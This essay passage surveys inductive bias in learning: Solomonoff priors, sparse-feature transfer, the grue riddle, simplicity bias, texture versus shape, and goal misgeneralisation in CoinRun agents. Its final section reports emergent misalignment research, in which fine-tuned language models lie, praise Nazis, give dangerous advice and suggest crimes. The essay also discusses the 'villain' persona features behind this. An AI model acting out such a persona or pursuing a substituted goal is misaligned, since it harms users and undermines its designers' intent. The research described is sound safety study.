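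Sterkenburg objects that an incomputable ideal gives real learners very little guidance. The argument for Solomonoff's prior was that it eventually learns every computable pattern, but no computable method has this property. For any computable method, we can find a universal machine that makes the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior, so the advice to approximate the prior rules out no computable method. Arguing for one machine over the others means arguing for a particular inductive bias. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that defenders can't combine their two usual answers. They answer the worry about language by saying that predictions converge in the long run, and the worry about incomputability by using computable approximations, but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour.

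The vantage point partly answers this objection, since it implies that a learner should use the machine and records it already has. But it doesn't restore the guarantee for real learners, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether neural networks favour short programs in general.

### Rules that use few features

In his 2011 essay, Aaronson calls the same-distribution assumption the most serious drawback of classical learning theory. He and his colleagues relax it in their 2026 paper, where they measure simplicity by counting features instead of program symbols.

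Suppose each case is a list of n features, and call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Let f be the true rule and h any rule that gets all the training cases right, and suppose both are k-sparse. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses, which has at most 2k members. The theorem is that, with enough training cases, h will very probably be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the test cases for every test distribution in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training, even if all the other features change arbitrarily.

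The proof first uses the classical theory to show that h rarely disagrees with f on the training distribution. Whether they disagree on a given case depends only on the features in A, which have the same distribution in training and testing, so h and f disagree equally rarely in testing.

The number of training cases needed is

m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The number d is the VC-dimension of the rules on k given features, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way.

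The term k log n is the price of not knowing in advance which features matter. There are at most n^k ways to choose them, and the price grows with the logarithm of that number. Aaronson and colleagues also give a bound with explicit constants: the VC-dimension of all k-sparse rules together is at most 4d + 10k ln n. If the features are yes-or-no questions and every rule on the chosen k is allowed, d is 2^k, which gives these values:

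| Features used (k) | Features available (n) | 4d | Price of the search (10k ln n) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 32 | 207 | 239 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 32 | 414 | 446 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 691 | 4,787 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 1,382 | 5,478 |

Because the constant is unspecified, these figures show how the requirement grows, not actual sample sizes. Having a thousand times as many features only doubles the part of the requirement that comes from searching through them, so irrelevant features add little. The match between training and test can also be approximate. If every reasonably common kind of test case, as described by the features in A, was at least a tenth as common in training, the learner needs a little over ten times as many examples.

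The condition has to cover the features of h as well as those of f. In the red pixel example, suppose the true rule is x and the learner chose x ⊕ y. The distribution of cats and dogs could be identical in training and test, and the learner would still get every photo with a yellow pixel wrong. When k is 2, the theorem doesn't exclude x ⊕ y, but it limits the guarantee for that rule to test photos in which the pixel stays red. To exclude the rule, we need the further preference for using fewer features. Designers can't fully check the condition, because they usually don't know which features the true rule uses.

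### Emeraldness and its flipped twin

Aaronson and colleagues apply this to a small model of the riddle. Each stone has two features: the time t, and its "emeraldness" e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The learner has to output 1 if the stone is green and 0 if it is blue, and all its training cases come from before a time T. The two rules are

- *green*: f(t, e) = e
- *grue*: f(t, e) = e if t < T, and 1 − e otherwise

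The green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two, so a preference for sparse rules selects green. The theorem then covers stones examined after T, if emeralds are as common among them as before. It gives no such guarantee for the grue rule, because that rule uses the time and every time in the test is new.

But we could have described the same stones differently. Let e′ be emeraldness flipped after T, so that e′ equals e before T and 1 − e from T onwards:

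| Stone | e | e′ | Green rule | Grue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald before T | 1 | 1 | green | green |
| Sapphire before T | 0 | 0 | blue | blue |
| Emerald after T | 1 | 0 | green | blue |
| Sapphire after T | 0 | 1 | blue | green |

If the learner receives t and e′, the grue rule is f(t, e′) = e′, which uses one feature. The green rule is e′ before T and 1 − e′ afterwards, which uses two. A learner with the same preference for sparse rules, given the same stones and labels, therefore chooses grue.

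The theorem holds in both descriptions. It assumes that the true rule is sparse in the features the learner receives, so "one feature is enough" is a different assumption about the world when the features are t and e′. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that one could set up the cat-and-dog problem so that x ⊕ y is the natural rule and x the complicated one, and they take as a premise that the world comes to us through distinguished features.

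### Combinations of features

They do remove one kind of dependence on the description. In many datasets the coordinates are arbitrary, and the first layer of a neural network usually mixes them anyway. So they generalise sparse rules to "subspace juntas", which depend on the input only through k linear combinations of its features:

f(x) = g(Wx)

where W is a matrix with k rows. If we rotate or stretch the coordinates, W changes but k stays the same, and a version of the transfer theorem still holds. Now the training and test distributions have to match on the subspace spanned by the combinations that f and h use.

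This doesn't help with e′, because e′ is not a linear combination of t and e. For a given emerald, e′ jumps from 1 to 0 at time T, and a linear function can't jump. So k can still change when we replace e with e′.

The number of dimensions doesn't separate green from grue even in the original description. Suppose time is measured in years and T is 2030, and let s = t + 1000e. An emerald has s = 3026 in 2026 and s = 3031 in 2031, while a sapphire has s = 2026 and s = 2031 in those years. For any date within a thousand years of T, the grue rule outputs "green" exactly when s is at least 2030 and less than 3030. Both rules therefore need only one linear combination. Counting the cut-offs along each rule's combination would still favor green, because the green rule needs one and the grue rule needs two. But if e′ replaces e in the formula, the green rule needs two and the grue rule needs one.

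Searching over combinations also takes much more data than searching over features. The function g has to come from a restricted class, or no finite amount of data may be enough. Even for suitable classes, the bound on the VC-dimension grows in proportion to n rather than log n, and for some very simple classes this linear growth is unavoidable.

### A test on census data

Real data rarely fit any rule perfectly. For such data, Aaronson and colleagues prove that the test error is at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest training error that any rule in the class achieves, and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error for a single rule. The guarantee is therefore useful only if some sparse rule has low error on both the training and test data.

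They tried the idea on US census data from 2024. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 81,451 people from California for training and validation and 58,797 from Texas as the out-of-distribution test. Each person had 711 columns of data, of which 287 came from the questions normally used for this task. The model was logistic regression, which adds up the columns with a coefficient for each, and a penalty on large coefficients set many of them to exactly zero. Weakening the penalty let the model use more columns. These are some of the results, averaged over five random splits, with accuracy balanced between the two income groups:

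| Columns used | Accuracy, new Californians | Accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Beyond about 100 columns, accuracy in California hardly changes, while accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points. Someone who tested only on Californians would have no reason to prefer the sparser model. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states, as the theory would suggest.

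Aaronson and colleagues present this as an association, not a test of the theorem's condition. They compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns joint distributions, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. Also, between the last two rows, the model gains only 30 columns but loses 5.6 points in Texas. Part of that loss may come from larger coefficients, because the penalty limits the size of the coefficients as well as their number.

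### Where the features come from

The census columns were meaningful before the experiment began, because people had designed the questions. But the number of features a rule uses still depends on how the data is formatted. Occupation is one question, but the researchers turned it into 30 yes-or-no columns, so a rule that uses occupation could count as using one feature or 30. Designers can prevent the network from learning x ⊕ y by cropping the corner pixel out of every photo. But they have to suspect the pixel first, and if they remove a feature that matters, such as the date in a world where things change, the network can't learn the true rule.

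The senses are another possible source of distinguished features. Aaronson and colleagues give visual and auditory channels as examples, which is close to Quine's view that learners start with an innate sense of similarity. But emeraldness is not a sensory channel. A camera supplies pixels, and "cat or dog" depends on thousands of them. If we count each pixel as a feature, x ⊕ y uses at most one more feature than x, and a rule that happened to fit the training photos using three background pixels would be far sparser than either. Sparsity favours the intended rule by a clear margin only after something has turned the pixels into a feature like "cat".

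In a neural network, the earlier layers do this, so the features available to later layers depend on the architecture and training, and may not be the ones people would choose. In the Othello model, for example, expressing "mine" takes one feature and expressing "black" takes two. A small network can also compute e′ from t and e, or e from t and e′, so even a sensible input format doesn't determine which rule is sparse in later layers. We need experiments to find out which features a network builds.

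Aaronson's 2011 essay compares grue to a programming language that has no multiplication but has a built-in function for 17x − y − x² + 2xy. Any sensible programmer would define multiplication and forget the other function. He grants that why multiplication and "green" fit the world is a real problem, but he considers it a problem about the world that no analysis of language will solve. For colours we have part of an answer, since an instrument can measure a stone's colour without a clock. No instrument measures whether a human is safe, so a system that learns this concept has to build it from other features, and a rule that uses few of those features may not be the one its designers meant.

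## What classifiers and game-playing agents learn from ambiguous data

We can measure the implicit prior of a small neural network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured it over rules that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so each rule is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible rules. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. The fraction of draws that give a rule f estimates its prior probability, P(f).

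### Networks favour short rules

The network does not treat all rules alike. The probability of a rule has an upper limit that falls exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants. The exponential matters because the number of rules with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, so the network is about as likely to compute a simple rule as a complex one, even though nearly all rules are complex.

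Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference for simple rules to test whether it explains why networks generalise. In networks with tanh activations, drawing the starting parameters from a wider range makes complex rules more likely. The researchers estimate that with the weaker preference, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but complex rules are so numerous that together they had most of the probability. They then trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made errors on those inputs, and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker preference did much worse than the original when the true rule was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ rules that fit the training data did no better than chance.

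Combining the measured prior with Bayes's rule also predicted fairly well how complex the learned rules would be. In two standard image collections, weakening the preference for simplicity also increased the error on new images. The networks trained on these images were too large for a full calculation, so the evidence that the same mechanism is at work in them is less direct.

In these results, "short" means having low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Mingard and colleagues list the 128 inputs in a fixed order, write the answers as a string of 128 bits, and measure how much repetition the string contains, using a method related to file compression. They report that other measures give similar results.

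We can apply this measure to green and grue. Let the first input bit be 0 before time T and 1 afterwards, let the second be emeraldness e, and let the other five be irrelevant. In the usual order, the rules give these strings:

| Rule | If the second bit is e | If the second bit is e′ |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 32 zeros, 32 ones, 32 zeros, 32 ones | 32 zeros, 32 ones, 32 ones, 32 zeros |
| Grue | 32 zeros, 32 ones, 32 ones, 32 zeros | 32 zeros, 32 ones, 32 zeros, 32 ones |

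All of these strings are very repetitive, and replacing e with e′ swaps them. A preference for short rules explains why a network doesn't learn one of the billions of haphazard rules that also fit its data. But it does much less to explain why the network would learn green rather than grue, and any small advantage for one of them depends on how the designers encoded the stones.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's parameters small, a standard practice in training, already gives a very strong preference for algorithmically simple functions. It cites related proofs that link parameter size to the size of a logical circuit, and the complexity of certain two-layer networks to the length of a particular kind of logical formula. So the language in which a rule has to be short may vary with the kind of network.

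A learner's preference for simple solutions can also work against its designers when the problem is difficult. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that vision took millions of years to evolve and decades to engineer, so a very simple solution to a vision problem probably relies on a superficial feature that happens to work in the training data.

### Texture and shape

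Ordinary photos of cats show both the outline of a cat and its fur, so a network could learn to recognise either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and asked people and networks to choose one of 16 categories. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which combine information from small patches of an image, and had learned from ordinary ImageNet photos. Counting only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the results were:

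| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Texture is often enough to predict the label of an ImageNet photo. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It also had the right category in its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photos, while a network trained on ordinary photos did so for only 16.4% of the repainted ones. The same architecture can therefore learn to classify by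 texture or by shape, depending on the training data.

Later researchers have questioned whether the conflicting images measure a preference for texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer also painted the texture over the background, which gave the networks more texture than shape. Human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background shifted ordinary networks towards shape about as much as training on repainted photos did.

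The score can also mislead, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When CNNs could choose from all the ImageNet categories, they usually named neither the shape nor the texture in the conflicting images. They named the shape in only 4% of them and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed about the textures too. Their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

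Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photos, instead of using images with conflicting cues. Cutting a photo into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts such as ears. A filter smoothed away texture but kept most edges, and another version removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photos.

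| | Outline broken (3 × 3) | Parts broken (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude from these results that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear, and have no inherent bias towards texture. The shuffling makes this less certain because it also creates false edges between the pieces. Modern training methods sometimes include similar distortions, which may have prepared those networks for the test. Whether we call it texture or local shape, the basic ResNet-50 clearly relied on a feature that people can largely do without.

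Better training has narrowed the gap between networks and people, and CLIP almost matches people on this test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard image networks still rely more on texture in a new set of images whose shape and texture conflict, and that training guided by language shifts them towards shape. The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture in other domains, it relied more on colour in medical scans and more on texture in aerial and satellite images.

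### Equal scores on the usual tests

Networks with the same design and training data can also learn different rules. Mingard and colleagues trained their small network on the same 64 answers from 1,000 random starting points, and it learned many different rules, all of which fit the training data perfectly. When several rules do equally well on the data and the usual tests, the problem is called underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

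A stress test changes the inputs in a way that matters for the application, to find differences that the usual tests miss. According to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), researchers have used stress tests to show the consequences of underspecification in medical imaging, clinical prediction and the language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In such a test, some of the census models described earlier differed by several points in Texas, though they had done almost equally well on new Californians.

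A stress test can reveal differences only on the inputs someone thought to try. If two models disagree, we still need labels or human judgement to find out which one follows the intended rule.

### The agent that went right

The same ambiguity can affect what a system tries to do. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward.

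Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

To make this precise, they compare how likely an agent's path through a level would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following a fixed policy without one. If the path is more likely under the first explanation and the agent still gets little reward, its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost. The method needs a list of possible goals, which is easy to write for a grid and very hard for a realistic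 environment.

The rule "go to the wall" would also have worked in the training levels, so the researchers tested it by making the final wall permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. This kind of agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and it gave about the same values whether or not a coin was visible. A single training run had therefore produced two different rules, going right in the actor and reaching the wall in the critic, and neither was the intended one.

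Further experiments tested other ambiguities. In one, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, and a person with the same training might also have chosen the gem.

In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. When keys outnumbered chests, it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Collecting keys and opening chests were not equivalent goals even in training, but collecting keys was a good enough guide to reward.

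Other researchers have reproduced the CoinRun result. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. An agent that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, just by running into it. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another successful replication.

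Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. "Go right" plausibly does both. They don't measure how complex either goal is for the network, so the CoinRun result is consistent with a simplicity bias but doesn't test it directly.

### Patterns that people cannot see

In all these cases, people can easily understand the rule the network learned. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer, are harder to interpret. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to notice led a network to label a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such changes can contain information that helps classify normal photos.

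Buckner writes that researchers first thought adversarial examples exposed weaknesses peculiar to each network, caused by noise in its training data. But an image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training data, which often give it the same wrong label. Removing patterns that people can't see from the training photos also made networks harder to fool but less accurate on natural images, so it is difficult to dismiss all of these patterns as noise.

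Buckner argues that some useful patterns may be real features of the world that human senses miss. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see differences in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Other patterns may be artefacts, which carry information about the world but result partly from the way we process it. Buckner's examples include lens flares and the migraine aura that flickering sunlight reliably gave him when he cycled through a particular forest in Germany. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in the forest, but it was not a feature of the forest itself.

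When a network uses patterns that people can't see, we face a version of Goodman's riddle, because we have to decide which patterns to project onto new cases. Quine expected science to outgrow our innate sense of similarity, so a follower of Quine has a reason to adopt the network's patterns if they predict better than our categories. Buckner gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicted protein folding better than earlier models. He speculates that its predictions may depend on patterns spread across the whole molecule that people can't grasp.

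He proposes several ways to tell artefacts from real features:

- *Find the cause.* Some image generators used to produce checkerboard patterns. Engineers traced these to one step in the processing and could then reduce them.
- *Compare different methods.* A pattern that very different learners find independently is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.
- *Intervene.* If changing the pattern lets us control something else in the world, it is probably real. Treating the migraine would not have changed the forest.

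The second test has given mixed results so far. The patterns transfer between many networks, but most of these networks learned from labelled photos by similar methods. The patterns were of little use to the diffusion model that Li and colleagues trained without labels, which suggests that many of them come partly from supervised training. The third test is hard to apply to photos, because changing a pattern in a picture, even the outline of the ears, has no effect on the animal. We would have to alter part of the animal itself and see whether the rest of it changed.

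Whether these patterns are real matters a great deal to scientists, but less to designers who want a system to recognise cats as people do. Those designers would still call a dog with an invisible cat-like pattern a dog, even if the pattern reflects something true about cats. Buckner makes a similar point about artefacts, which he thinks we can only define relative to a purpose.

### Making the network learn the intended rule

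The most direct remedy is to add examples on which the rules give different answers. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. The agent learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been, and it kept using the location as a guide until the training positions covered quite a large area. In each case, the designers already knew they had to separate the object from its location, just as repainting ImageNet required someone to suspect that classifiers were relying on texture.

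Varied training can also fail if the cases that reveal a wrong goal are too rare. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always goes right then loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so the training signal to correct it is weak. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimizing the largest regret across levels, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent actually gets. On the rare levels, the agent that goes right may miss the whole reward, so its regret is high and training concentrates on those levels. In grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary random variation, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. They still need an environment generator that can produce the revealing levels, and a reward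 that is correct in them.

Another approach, invariant risk minimisation, compares several training environments. As Aaronson and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a representation of the data on which the same rule is best in every environment. Suppose fur colour indicates the right animal in 95% of photos from one city and 75% from another, while ear shape is right 80% of the time in both. If we pool equal numbers of photos from each city, colour looks better, at 85%, but the invariant method selects ear shape because its relation to the label stays the same. The training data must record which city each photo came from, and the misleading feature has to vary between the cities. If the corner pixel is red in both, the method gives no basis for choosing x over x ⊕ y.

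The learner could also find the rival rules itself by training several networks that all fit the labelled photos but disagree as much as possible on a set of unlabelled ones. A person would then label some of the photos on which the networks disagree. One photo with a yellow pixel would be enough to decide between x and x ⊕ y. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates, ten answers would reduce 1,024 rules to one. Similarly, an agent could ask its designers questions while acting. When it reaches a level in which the coin is not at the end, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to different moves, and the agent could ask which one its designers want.

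This requires less foresight than the other remedies, because nobody has to guess the rival rule. But the unlabelled photos have to include some of the new kind. If they all have red pixels, x and x ⊕ y give the same label to every photo, so the method can't distinguish them. The designers also have to decide how many rules to look for. Most ways to label the new photos correspond to no sensible concept, so the method depends on the network's inductive bias to produce plausible rules first. If the intended rule isn't among the candidates, the answers can only show that something is wrong.

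A less demanding check is to train a deliberately weak network on the same data. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* uses one to detect shortcuts, on the theory that if a very simple network can solve a hard problem, the data probably contain a superficial feature that predicts the answer. The designers have to know beforehand that the problem is hard. The check would also miss x ⊕ y, since a network too weak to recognise cats can't compute that rule either.

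Asking a person also assumes they know the answer. Anyone can see where the coin is or whether an altered photo still shows a dog. It is harder to tell whether someone in an unfamiliar situation is safe, especially if the deciding evidence isn't visible.

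## What language models infer from ambiguous fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means further training a language model on a smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with the answers the developers want. These examples are ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun levels, where "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. But a language model has learned from human writing how many sorts of people write, so the possible interpretations also include characters and intentions. The same answers can fit both a narrow habit, such as writing code in a certain way, and a person who would have that habit.

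### Insecure code and its controls

Jan Betley and co-workers found the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. After this training, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment.

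The model gave such answers only some of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

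Betley and co-workers also fine-tuned models on two control datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | The user wants | The assistant writes | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | code | flawed code, without a warning | yes |
| Secure | code | sound code | no |
| Educational | flawed code, for teaching | flawed code | no, in the original tests |

The educational set is the most informative. The assistant writes flawed code both there and in the insecure set, so "write flawed code" describes its answers equally well in both. But the flaws in the educational set help the user, who asked for them, while the hidden flaws in the insecure set do harm. The models therefore generalised from something like the intention behind the code.

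Later tests made this control less convincing. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational set and found significant misalignment when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. Stating that purpose in training had apparently confined the misalignment to certain contexts without removing it.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an absurdly wrong one. Models fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, unlike those fine-tuned on correct answers. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers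 had slightly more effect than absurd ones, though training on absurd answers also produced more responses that the graders set aside as incoherent.

Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each of its own answers. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad advice also made it broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

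But some data with no harmful content has a similar effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect. *Position* (2026) describes tests in which 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on odd tastes, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malign intent even here. That is possible, but it makes the explanation based on intent hard to refute. Alternatively, people with strange tastes may more often be unpleasant in the writing that models learn from.

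### A villain or a loss of manners

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested each by adding its direction to the activations of the original model. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned when added, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

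Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Adding a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model learned the category "villain" from human writing before fine-tuning, and bad advice fits that category well.

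The rival account is that fine-tuning weakens the model's earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* takes this view, and Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for it, since models that started out better aligned lost more alignment. However, Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, though it had little safety training to lose. This weakening may add to the effect in some models, but it can't be the whole explanation.

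What the model learns also depends on how the text is presented. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related experiment that put the harmful answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them. Human raters judged 26.3% of the model's later answers broadly misaligned when the prompt presented bad sports advice as a demonstration of how to answer, compared with 1.3% when it presented the same text as a document.

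### How often the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They used 240 prompts and compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Both have over 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. Larger models were more susceptible (correlation 0.67), which fits the idea that the effect requires a good grasp of human characters, though larger models also differ in other ways.

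Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice can give more of it without having changed more broadly. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong, so "evil" is probably too crude a name for what they learned.

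Surface features of the data matter as well. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. Forty sound examples seemed to be enough to remove the misalignment, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, so length distinguished the good examples from the bad. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model a second time.

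### Why the broad rule wins

A model trained on bad medical advice could follow the narrow rule "give bad medical advice" or the general rule "do harm", since both fit the examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of the two by Soligo, Turner, Nanda and co-workers. By measures of efficiency and stability, the general solution is much easier to reach. A solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters is enough to fit the data well, and stable if the fit survives small disturbances to the parameters. Training moves in small, noisy steps, so it should tend to find such solutions and stay near them. This is evidence about which category is natural in the sense that the learner favours it.

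Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several schedules, some of which raised the rate repeatedly. A run that fitted the data at least as well as another but behaved better on other questions might have learned a narrower rule. They found no meaningful difference of this kind, and the largest gap shrank as they added test questions. They searched with only one dataset and one model, so there may still be narrow solutions that their schedules didn't reach.

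A more direct method is to penalise the model for changing too much:

total loss = task loss + λ × (distance from the original model's output probabilities)

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A larger λ makes any change more expensive, so the model has a reason to change only where the task requires it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives results for a related setting, in which a Qwen model learned from another model's malicious responses:

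| Penalty | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL, λ = 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, λ = 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, λ = 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| limit on one internal direction | 6.5% | 99.9% |

The KL penalty reduced misalignment but made the model considerably worse at the task. The method in the last row, which restricted movement along a single direction connected with the unwanted trait, didn't reduce accuracy, although its misalignment rate varied widely between runs. In this setting, then, a model could learn the task almost perfectly while acquiring much less of the broad trait, so the need to fit the examples doesn't explain why ordinary training produced that trait.

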